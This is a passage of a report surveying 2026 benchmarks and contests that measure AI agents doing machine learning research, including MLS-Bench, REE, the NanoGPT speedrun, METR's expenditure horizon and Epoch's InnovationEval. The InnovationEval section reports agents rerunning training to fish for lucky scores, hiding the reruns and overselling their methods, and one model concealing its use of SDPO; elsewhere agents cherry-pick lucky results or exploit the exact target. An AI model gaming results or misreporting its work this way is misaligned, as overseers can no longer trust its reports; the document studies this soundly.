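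ResearchGym appeared in the same month and used newer papers, all from 2025 conferences. Its five tasks divide into 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings for the same method. The agent starts with working code for the weaker methods that each paper compared with its own. It therefore has two human standards to meet, since it must first beat these weaker methods and then try to match the paper's own.

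The main agent, which used GPT-5, met the first of these standards in only one of its 15 runs. On average it produced valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, and its progress levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe the agent as impatient, overconfident in weak hypotheses and poor at keeping track of parallel experiments. Agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in their developers' own scaffolds had similar trouble.

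In its one successful run, the agent had to explain which parts of a time series had led a model to its prediction. It improved on the weaker methods by 11.5% and beat the solution in the original paper, which a leading conference had selected as a spotlight. GPT-5 could therefore perform at a publishable level on this problem, but not reliably. If the researchers had reported only the best run on each task, the agent would have appeared to beat the experts on one task in five.

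### Mid-2026: stronger models under stricter rules

NatureBench tested 12 models without web search. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, matched the published result on 47.8% of the 90 tasks and surpassed it on 17.8%, or 16 tasks. To count as surpassing the published result, an agent had to beat it by more than 0.1 on the benchmark's measure of relative improvement. This threshold makes the 17.8% stronger evidence of real improvements, but also lower than a count of all wins would be.

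The NatureBench team took the human scores from the published papers instead of rerunning every method under the agent's budget. That matters because the team attributed 24.4% of failures to too little computing, and in those cases an agent may have had a reasonable idea but not enough computing to carry it out. The largest share of failures, 45.1%, came from choosing the wrong method. Misunderstanding the task was not a major cause.

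*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter test, designed to measure whether agents can invent machine learning methods that work beyond the case for which they were developed. It has 140 tasks in 12 fields, including language models, robotics and weather forecasting. In each task, the agent may change only one component, such as the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training.

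Several rules block the easier ways of raising a score:

- The agent has to compete with at least three strong human methods, including the best that the researchers could reproduce. It can read the full code for all of them, so remembering a known method is no great advantage.
- The human methods run in the same code and under the same training settings as the agent's. If one of them fails to reproduce its published performance, the researchers revise or reject the task.
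- The agent cannot train for longer than the human methods do, and a limit on parameters stops it from winning with a bigger model.
- The method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. A large gain in one setting does not make up for failure in another.

An agent might raise accuracy by three points on one dataset and lower it by one point on two others. It would beat the human baseline on a benchmark that used only the first dataset, but would probably lose on MLS-Bench.

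Lyu and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the full set of tasks. They tested ten more, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on a harder subset of 30 tasks. The agents were far from reliably beating the human methods. They were better at tuning than at inventing, and extra search, computing or background information did not solve the problem. According to Lyu and colleagues, the agents struggled to plan experiments, make good use of a limited number of trials and work out what the results implied for larger models.

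One of these rules may also handicap invention. The researchers let the agent edit only as much of the code as it needs to implement every established strong method, so it can't submit an unconventional method that requires a change elsewhere. The experiments are also small. One pass through all 140 tasks takes about 705 hours on an H100, or roughly five hours per task. The researchers checked that the scaled-down experiments still rank the human methods in their published order, which is good evidence that the small versions are informative about known methods but weaker evidence that they are informative about new ones.

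### Late 2026: agents ahead on most problems

By November, *REE* (Xuan, 2026) had introduced a benchmark of 100 specialist-reviewed problems from active research in 23 domains. The agent receives a working solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%. The wins covered all five of the benchmark's broad scientific areas, and on average both agents passed the expert solution within two hours. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) names GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 as the other two models tested and reports that hidden tests decided the final scores.

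These are strong results. Xuan evaluated the expert solutions under conditions comparable to the agents', so the wins do not simply reflect better hardware, and 100 problems are too many for a few lucky runs to explain the wins. However, the baseline is an established expert solution, which may not be the best anyone has achieved. A field can keep using a standard method for years because it is reliable and well understood, even though a specialist could get a better score on a particular dataset. Beating an established solution is therefore a real improvement, but a smaller one than beating the best known result.

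*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a baseline closer to a record, the published code from 48 computer science papers. It deletes the code for each paper's main contribution and leaves the rest in place. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents had five hours, without internet access, to write something better than the deleted code. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks, or 58%. Two versions of Gemini 4 succeeded on 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 24 and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The published code runs in the same repository as the agents' code, on the paper's own test cases, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons between finished programs.

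Performance still varies greatly between models. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has agents build parts of an AI system and compares their work with human-built references. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat the reference on all six tasks and had an overall index of 1.25, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. On the inference task, which involves running a trained model efficiently, six of the 11 agents scored zero. Testing only a mid-ranking model would have led to the conclusion that agents cannot compete with people on these tasks.

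### The same model with the score hidden

Claude Opus 5.5 was also tested on FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in the same month as REE. The time limit was again 12 hours, but Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that none of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 challenges. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average normalised score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

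The challenges are all in machine learning. One is to find a way to pretrain language models without backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how each parameter should change. Agents have H100 GPUs, tools for generating synthetic data, and collections of papers and datasets. They do not have direct access to the criteria for the final score, so they have to invent their own measures of progress, run experiments and decide how far to trust the results. A hidden evaluation then scores the final model or method.

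FrontierML's challenges all lack the quick, reliable score that makes optimisation tasks easy for agents. An agent that has to design its own measure may spend 12 hours improving the wrong thing. The scaling-law task in RE-Bench posed a similar problem, because participants saw no score until the end.

An agent that misses a target has done worse than human researchers only if a person has reached that target under the same conditions, so the missed targets don't show that humans beat the agents on all 25 challenges. Some of the challenges, such as replacing backpropagation in 12 hours, are also so ambitious that few human teams would expect to succeed.

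### Why the results look contradictory

A reader who compared only the headlines would find agents beating published work on 20% of tasks in February, 18% in June and 86% in November. These percentages count different things:

| Benchmark | Strongest models tested | What the agent starts with | Where the human score comes from | What the method has to work on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS-Bench | GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss-120b | Data, no solution code | The papers | One dataset | Beat the best published result on 4 of 20 tasks |
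| ResearchGym | GPT-5, with extra runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Code for weaker methods | The papers, after a successful check | Several datasets or settings | GPT-5 beat the weaker methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| MLS-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on a subset | Code for the best human methods | A rerun in the same code | At least three settings | No reliable wins |
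| NatureBench | Claude Opus 4.7 | Data, no solution code | The papers | Hidden data from the same paper | Clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of tasks |
| REE | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | A working solution | A run under comparable conditions | Hidden tests | Beat the expert solution on 86% and 81% of problems |
| FrontierCS 2 | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 | The authors' code without its key part | The authors' code in the same repository | The paper's own test cases | Beat the authors' code on 28 of 48 tasks |

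Newer models explain part of the rise. REE's two best agents are much more recent than anything in AIRS-Bench or ResearchGym, and Singularity-Bench's results confirm that the choice of model can make a large difference on identical tasks. But model date can't explain all of it, because results also vary widely for the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human solution on 86% of REE's problems and 58% of FrontierCS 2's, but reached the target on none of FrontierML's challenges. Those differences must come from the tasks, baselines, budgets and scaffolds.

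Results probably depend heavily on the strength of the baseline. The main contribution of a recent paper is harder to beat than an established method, and the best of several reproduced methods is harder still. Results also depend on how a win is defined. On NatureBench, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the published result far more often than it clearly beat it, so counting every small improvement as a win might have produced a noticeably higher win rate.

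The effect of starter code is less obvious. A working solution saves the agent hours of data loading and debugging, and guarantees that it has something to submit. Yet ResearchGym also provided working code, and the agents rarely improved on it. Starter code can even hold an agent back if the agent keeps adjusting an approach that it should abandon. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) tests writing an algorithm from nothing separately from improving a mature program. The first task requires the agent to find a competitive structure, while the second requires it to understand somebody else's design well enough to see what is still worth changing. The study also uses demanding human baselines, including a program derived from the winner of a 2018 optimisation challenge, because an agent can write working code that is still far behind the best specialists' work.

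Rerunning the human solution makes a comparison fairer, but the comparison can still favour either side. A method designed for a large cluster may do badly on one graphics processor, and the agent would then beat a weakened version of it. If the benchmark uses the published score instead, the agent may have only a day of computing to match a result that took a week. Reporting both comparisons, as the job-shop study did, would be most informative.

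MLS-Bench differs most clearly from the other tests in requiring solutions to generalise. An agent working on one problem can fit its solution to that problem's quirks, which is sensible if the problem itself matters. A company with one slow script, for example, benefits from a speed-up that works only on that script. But a researcher looking for a better way to train models needs an improvement that also works on other data and at larger sizes, and the agents of mid-2026 seldom found one.

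These studies don't show how much each factor contributes, because several factors change at once between benchmarks. A good first step would be to run Claude Opus 5.5 on MLS-Bench under the original rules. If it did nearly as well there as on REE, newer models would account for most of the rise. If it did badly, the gap between solving one problem well and finding a general method would have persisted through two generations of models.

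### How the winning solutions work

REE's scores are easier to interpret alongside the agents' submissions. Xuan finds that the agents' best solutions mostly adapt or combine the field's established methods. For example, an agent might take a standard algorithm, adapt it to the structure of the data and add a technique from a neighbouring area.

Studies with much less favourable results found something similar. In NatureBench, the most important route to success, accounting for 45.5% of validated successes, was to turn a scientific task into a familiar kind of prediction problem, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Lupidi and colleagues also found that some of the solutions that beat the published record combined approaches. Human experts who assessed the agents' work on MLS-Bench found that genuinely new mechanisms were rare and often weakly justified.

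This pattern fits the speed of the wins on REE. Two hours is enough to try many known techniques, and an agent that has read the literature of many fields may know a useful one that the specialists in this field have never tried. The pattern also helps explain why success on REE need not carry over to MLS-Bench, where the agent is given the known methods and must improve on all of them.

A performance score alone doesn't show whether an idea is new or an old one applied well. InnoGym, another benchmark, therefore scores novelty separately from performance gain. An agent can score highly on novelty with an unusual method that performs badly, or on performance with careful tuning. But the novelty score depends on the earlier work chosen for comparison, so a method may look new only because the closest precedent is missing.

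Recombination is also a large part of ordinary human research. Many published methods adapt an existing technique to a new kind of data, and some of them have been very useful. Evidence that agents mostly recombine known methods would therefore distinguish agents from human researchers only if the same judges assessed both sets of solutions, without knowing which were which, and found less recombination in the human work.

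## Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, and what each gain costs

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It preserves much more of the history behind its results than published papers do. Anyone can read the code for every record, so evaluators can start an agent from an old record and compare its progress with what people did next.

### How the contest works

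Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on a collection of web text called FineWeb until it reaches a validation loss of 3.28. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 is equivalent to choosing among e^3.28, or roughly 27, equally likely tokens.

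The main track scores elapsed time on a machine with eight H100 processors. Contestants can change the model's architecture, the optimizer, the low-level code and the training settings. The optimizer track counts training steps instead, where a step is one update of the model's parameters. Its rules fix the model and the data, so contestants can change only the optimizer and closely related settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update). A method that needs fewer steps wins even if each step takes twice as long.

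Training involves randomness, so the same script ends with a slightly different loss each time. On both tracks, contestants have to repeat a run enough times to show that a new record isn't luck.

### Two years of human records

METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut training time on the main track from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

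METR sorted the records by where their main idea came from. Techniques taken straight from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas invented for the speedrun made it 1.6 times faster. Multiplied together, these factors give a total speedup of roughly 31. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, but a third of the later ones were. Contestants spent the early months catching up with published research and then increasingly had to find ideas of their own. An agent that starts from a late record therefore faces a harder problem than one that starts from an early one, even though the goal is the same.

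The one early invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers have since used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. So the contest has produced at least one idea important to AI companies. Other tricks may work only at this small size, and METR warns against assuming that they carry over to larger models.

Four of the records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a human. One of these agents, Station, found that a setting had no effect in the compiled code, which nobody had noticed for months. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep but found them similar to typical human contributions from the same period. The public record doesn't show how much the humans steered these agents, how much computing power the agents used or how many attempts failed. Measuring these requires running agents under known conditions.

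### From copying records to setting them

The earliest large test was *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025). It had agents reproduce improvements that people had already made, a much less demanding task than setting a new record, and measured how much of each speed-up they recovered. Models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet struggled even with pseudocode, an outline of the program they had to write. Since they could not reliably implement known ideas, there was little reason to expect them to find new ones.

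Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, released in May 2026, measures how much of five months of human progress AI agents can recover. The agents recovered 9.3%. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, each agent had about 2.7 days on one machine with eight H100s, and no internet access.

In the same month Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, reported in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that agents had beaten the human record on the optimizer track. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked for two weeks, each in its own developer's scaffold. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, while the human record was 2,990. The agents carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 time. That is 27 times the processor time of one NanoGPT-Bench run, though two agents shared it.

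Staff intervened around 100 times, so these were not standalone runs in this report's sense. Mostly they only checked what an agent was doing, but sometimes they stopped it from breaking the rules or fixating on one method. One early instruction had a large effect. The agents had been treating 3,500 steps as the final target, and staff told them to keep improving after each new record. Opus 4.7 also kept stopping to ask for directions, which left it idle for about 22 hours of its first session.

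The agents could also read other contestants' submissions. Opus 4.7's final recipe used Contra-Muon, a contestant's variant of Muon. The agent found it only because staff restarted the agent and it looked at the submissions again. Prime Intellect tried one session in which every idea had to pass a check for novelty, and neither agent improved on the baseline. The 60-step lead over the human record therefore came mostly from combining and tuning public ideas. The agents did this useful work quickly, but they depended on people to keep supplying the ideas.

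### 153 runs without the internet

Prime Intellect removed most of this help in August 2026, when it did 153 runs with 18 models on the optimizer track. Each agent had eight H200s, a training script with baseline settings, a rulebook and one message with the instruction to keep reducing the number of steps. It had information that a better method existed but could not look that method up.

To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times from fixed random seeds and reach an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe that only just met the real target of 3.28 would pass this test by luck about once in a thousand tries. Under this rule, the baseline needed 3,290 steps, slightly more than the 3,250 that the contest's organisers had accepted for it. The best human result was 2,600 steps, from a submission that the organisers had not yet merged. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, 564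 fewer than the baseline, which is 81.7% of the 690-step gap between the baseline and the best human result.

Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% of the gap, Kimi K3 52.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9% and GPT-5.5 8.1%. Small differences in this ranking mean little, because two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically ended 54 steps apart after 24 hours, almost 8% of the gap. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one, so the scores reflect each model's better runs.

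The share of the gap closed can overstate the share of the work done. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's result after one day, when Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap by saving 280 steps on the first day and 284 over the next 7.7 days. If savings keep getting harder to find, the last 126 steps could take longer than all the earlier savings combined.

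The models mostly found the same ideas but differed more in how well they tested them. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one bad run, or treated their own bugs as evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique this way. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer improve any single setting, it tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together.

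Prime Intellect had also given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much the loss varies between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. Such careful experimentation is a large part of ordinary research. However, none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect couldn't tell whether this was due to the models or the narrow rules of the track.

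METR uses its own constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to evaluate models before release. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 this task and four others during ten business days of access. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on this speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

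### Why one contest gives both 9.3% and 81.7%

| | NanoGPT-Bench | Prime Intellect, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Main (training time) | Optimizer (training steps) |
| What 100% means | Five months of human progress | The 690 steps between a tuned baseline and the best human claim |
| Length of run | About 2.7 days | Up to 8.7 days |
| Hardware | Eight H100s | Eight H200s |
| Internet access | None | None |
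| Result | 9.3% | 81.7% |

On the optimizer track, an agent adjusts a small part of the program and gets a clear numerical result, which suits a system that can run hundreds of experiments. On the main track, the agent may also have to redesign the model or rewrite low-level code, and a change that saves training steps can still make the run take longer.

The choice of end points can change a percentage even more. In May the human record on the optimizer track was 2,990 steps, 300 below the baseline of 3,290, and Fable 5's result would have closed 188% of that gap. By August someone had claimed 2,600 steps, which lowered the figure for the same result to 81.7%. The later human submissions may have drawn on the recipes that Prime Intellect's agents published in May, in which case the human end point includes some AI work.

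Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, then cut the main track's record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 with a lookup table of which words tend to follow which phrases. Brunborg built the table on the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, and the model learned how much weight to give the table's predictions. The same improvement by an agent closes a different share of the gap depending on the end point. An agent that cuts 1.3 seconds (1.5%) from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds closes 7.1% of the gap to a later record of 67.56 seconds, 2.8% of the gap to 39.9 seconds, and 1.6% of the gap to 6.7 seconds.

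Fable 5 ran for about three times as long as a NanoGPT-Bench agent, which explains some of the difference. But it had closed 41% of the gap after one day, so the extra time can't explain most of it. Newer models probably account for a good deal of the difference. GPT-5.5, one of the leading models when NanoGPT-Bench came out, managed only 8.1% in August.

That figure also suggests how much access to other people's work can matter. In May, when GPT-5.5 could read current submissions, it reached 2,950 steps, which would close 49% of the August gap. Without them it reached 3,234. The May agents also had more time and human supervision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access. Still, a study that lets agents read the latest records measures how well they build on a field's current work, rather than how far they get with what they remember.

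### The expenditure horizon

These percentages leave out cost. An agent that closes half a gap for $500 is a much better buy than one that does it for $50,000, and either might be worse value than hiring a person. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that puts both on one scale.

Suppose a company has a budget of c dollars to make a program faster. Let H(c) be the improvement it could expect from spending the money on people, and A(c) the improvement it could expect from spending it on an agent, whose tokens and experiments the budget must cover. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which A(c) = H(c). The agent achieves more at smaller budgets, and people achieve more at larger ones.

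For example, suppose people make a program 1% faster for every $2,500 they spend. An agent makes it 0.9% faster with its first $500 and 1.0% faster by $1,000, then finds no further improvement however long it runs. The curves cross at $2,500, where both have gained 1.0%, so that is the expenditure horizon.

A sensible company would stop the agent well before that. The agent's last 0.1% costs $500, while people would charge $250 for it, so the company should switch to people once the agent has spent $500. By then the company has a 0.9% improvement that people would have produced for $2,250, so it has saved $1,750, which METR calls the cost saving. The cost saving is closer to what an agent is worth, but METR finds the expenditure horizon easier to explain and estimate.

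METR argues that if the company spent another $500 to run the agent again, it would gain less than another 0.9%. It compares the problem to picking apples when agents can reach only the lower branches. The first run takes most of the apples within reach and leaves few for the second. People can climb higher, so their progress continues. In this model, how much an agent can gain depends on how much previous agents have already done, and hardly at all on how much people have done.

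### What people spend on a 1% gain

Nobody logged their hours during the speedrun, so METR estimated the human time by interviewing two prolific contributors about six of their records. They remembered spending 142 hours on improvements that added up to 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. For one record, the contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days.

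METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the hours. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1%, but for the six records METR could check, they were about 37% too low in total. The estimates for individual records also matched the contributors' answers poorly. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the model estimated about seven, because a small change to the code had followed a great deal of reading and testing. METR scaled the estimates up to match the interviews and settled on 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

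This rate roughly matches the contest's history. METR puts the total human effort up to April 2026 at about $250,000, of which about $200,000 came after the early period of borrowing known techniques. At $2,500 each, $200,000 pays for 80 improvements of 1%, which would leave 0.99^80, or 45%, of the starting time. The actual records left 43%. The check isn't independent, since the $2,500 and $200,000 figures rest on the same estimates of hours, but it shows that a constant rate describes this period well.

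The rate leaves out some of the human effort. One contributor spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, and didn't assign those hours to any particular record. Some records used ideas from published research, whose authors had already done much of the work. METR found that an original idea took roughly eight times as much effort per 1% gain as an imported one. The true human effort is therefore probably higher than the rate suggests, which would make agents look better by comparison.

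### What METR's agents bought with $10,000

METR started six agents from record 78, the 85.56-second script from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had continuous access to 32 H100s. METR then reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times.

The gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns because these agents had only selected lucky results, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had a final improvement of about 1.5%, for a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, for a horizon of $2,300. Gains of this size are equivalent to one or two human contributions.

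If Opus 4.8 used its whole budget, each 1% gain cost about $6,700, well over twice METR's estimate for people. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its own scaffold was partly responsible, because agents with 32 processors always available had little reason to be selective about experiments. A more economical scaffold would lower the cost of each gain, but METR doesn't expect it to raise the total gain much.

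The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. These accounted for roughly 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 measured where the time went in each training step, then reorganised how the program loads its data, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one". Another of its changes stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the 3.28 target. The maintainer would have rejected this one because it saves time only by exploiting the exact target. The maintainer described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for training other models.

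METR concluded that autonomous agents had so far had a minimal effect on progress in the speedrun, but the models in its runs are now old. In Prime Intellect's August study, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap and Fable 5 closed more than twice as much. That study used the other track, so its figures can't be converted into dollars, but the 2026 models released since METR's runs would probably have longer horizons.

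### How far the assumptions matter

METR tested how its two best results would change if human work were cheaper or more expensive than it had estimated.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost gives the agent's improvement at the point where the curves cross. For Opus 4.8, the improvements are about 0.12%, 1.3% and 1.4%. The agent's curve is almost flat at the two higher costs, so a fourfold increase in the human cost raises the horizon about fourfold. At the lowest cost, people overtake the agent almost immediately, and the horizon falls by a factor of 27. METR says the order of the models stays roughly the same, but GPT-5.5 leads at $1,000 per 1%. The $14,400 horizon is above the nominal spending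 limit for a run, so it seems to be based on the assumption that the curve would have stayed flat after the agent stopped.

The method works best when progress comes in small, regular steps, and less well for large jumps such as Brunborg's record. Cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 is equivalent to about 178 successive cuts of 1%, which would cost around $440,000 at METR's rate. That is more than METR's estimate of the cost of all human work on the contest up to April 2026. METR presents $2,500 as a local rate for a period when no single contribution gained more than 8%, far less than this jump. A rate based on typical gains can't be used to judge whether people or agents are more likely to find the next large one.

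The starting point is also a compromise. When METR started agents from a record of November 2024, some of them recalled later records from their training data. Starting from Record 78 avoided this problem, since none of the models showed any knowledge of later records. But Record 78 already contained improvements by other agents, which may have left fewer easy ones to find. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train models on the speedrun itself, and a model trained on it would do better here than on an unfamiliar problem.

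There may also be no crossing, because the expenditure horizon exists only if agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. Once an agent gives a better return at every budget, METR suggests reporting the cost of each further 1% separately for agents and people. It notes that AI research would count as automated under many definitions if agents reached this point across all of it.

### Which budget to hold equal

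A comparison can also hold elapsed time equal instead of money. RE-Bench did this and found that people overtook agents within a working day. Elapsed time is useful for knowing how soon a result will arrive, but it measures effort poorly when agents can run many experiments at once. The length of the run also greatly affects comparisons between agents. After one day, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5, less than the usual difference between two runs of the same model. Its final lead was 194 steps, but its run had lasted three times as long.

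Prime Intellect gave every agent the same machine, which is useful for comparing models but less useful for comparing agents with people. One of METR's interviewees used a single free processor for most of his work, and the two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on computing across all their records. As one of them put it, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Giving them 32 H100s would have greatly raised their costs and might have helped them very little. Limiting an agent to one processor would take away its main advantage, the ability to test so many variants. OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the main track allowed one H100 for less than a day, so its results could differ greatly from METR's without either being wrong.

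A limit on tokens has no human equivalent. It can show which model does more with the same amount of text, but tokens from different models have different prices, and the count leaves out the cost of experiments. The GPT-5.6 Sol run used 2.9 billion tokens and the Opus 5 run 183 million, yet Opus 5 got further. Prime Intellect's equal-token comparison counts only the tokens a model writes, not those it reads. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were the top two models whether Prime Intellect equalised time, experiments or output tokens.

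Tokens, processors and wages can all be counted in money, which makes total cost the best basis for deciding whether to hire a person or run an agent. But total cost also depends on prices. If experiments account for 80% of an agent's costs and the price of processors halves, the agent becomes 40% cheaper without getting any better at research. METR's comparison is also slightly uneven, because the agents' costs include computing and the human rate does not. Adding computing to the human rate would change little for these contributors, who spent so little on it, but in research that needs large training runs it could be the largest cost for both people and agents.

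## Tests of whole research projects

An agent in the speedrun can measure its progress by checking the loss after every run. There is no such measure when an agent has to explain why a language model's personality changes after further training. The agent has to choose a hypothesis, design an experiment that could disprove it, and decide whether a disappointing result means the idea is bad or the experiment was just too small.

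Early mistakes of this kind can undermine the rest of a project. An agent that tests a good idea on a poor dataset will drop the idea and put its later work, however competent, into a worse one. It can't detect the problem from its own measurements, because it chose both the data and the measure of success. Evaluators therefore need a judge that the agent doesn't control. They can hide a result that human researchers have already reached and compare the agent's result with it, or they can ask experts on the question to read the agent's work. Expert review is slow but works for any project, including those without a numerical result, which the hidden comparison can't score.

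### Reinventing a training method

The research institute Epoch AI built a hidden comparison, InnovationEval, around one recent machine learning paper, which introduced SDPO (Self-Distillation Policy Optimization). SDPO is a method for post-training, which means improving a model that has already learned from a large body of text. With SDPO, the model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports InnovationEval's first results, from October.

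GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 15 days, and had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Any new method with a gain similar to SDPO's was enough. Epoch expressed each agent's improvement over the existing method as a share of SDPO's improvement.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training significantly slower, and extra training time can raise a score even if the method is no better. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

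Fable 5 may have been an unlucky choice for this test because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The limits can't have been very broad, since Fable 5 had the best result of the 18 models in Prime Intellect's speedrun test, but they could have affected its result here.

Anyone who read only the agents' write-ups would have thought that both had succeeded. When they stopped making progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores. This works because scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even for a useless method. The transcripts show that both agents knew they were inflating their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model).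 Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

Both agents also oversold their ideas. They described their mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had relied on, according to their own reasoning. Owen and Bye don't call the write-ups directly untrue, and can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. For a company that wants to delegate research, the cause may matter less than the need to check every result, which uses up part of the time the agent was supposed to save.

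### When the models already knew the answer

While Epoch was finishing the study, AI companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Runs with these models could therefore test only whether they could make the idea work, not whether they would have come up with it. None of them fully succeeded. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by building on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for the name "SDPO" but didn't mention SDPO when presenting its method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results. Fable 5 scored lower than the original method even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

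The Fable 5.1 run is particularly informative because the agent abandoned a method that evaluators knew worked. Evaluators usually can't know whether an abandoned hypothesis was any good. In this case, the agent must have either implemented the method badly or drawn the wrong conclusion from its experiments.

Poor execution therefore explains some of the agents' shortfall, along with a lack of ideas. It's hard to say how much is due to execution, because the people who produced SDPO's score had developed the method and knew how to tune it. Human researchers who reimplement somebody else's method may also fall short of the published score.

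With a single target paper, the test can show that nobody should yet rely on agents for results of this quality, but not how agents compare with a typical researcher, because SDPO, like any published baseline, was selected for its success. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours might also end up well below half of SDPO's gain, but nobody has tested this.

The SDPO paper is also becoming less useful as a target. It dates from January 2026, and by October the newest models had learned about it in training. Epoch plans to expand and repeat the test, but scores on a different paper could change because the target is easier or harder, even if the models are no better.

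### Authors grading agents on their own questions

Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem in their July 2026 case studies by choosing two papers that were not yet public. In their method, which they call a shadow evaluation, an agent works on a paper's central question without seeing the paper, and the human authors grade its answer as they would a conference submission.

One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift happens when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. The human authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches. Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold that works with models from different companies.

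The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the distribution-shift paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Kirgis and colleagues had asked a group of their coauthors for predictions beforehand. Of the 11 who predicted whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, nine expected that they would. The group's median estimate of the chance of a weak accept or better was 30%.

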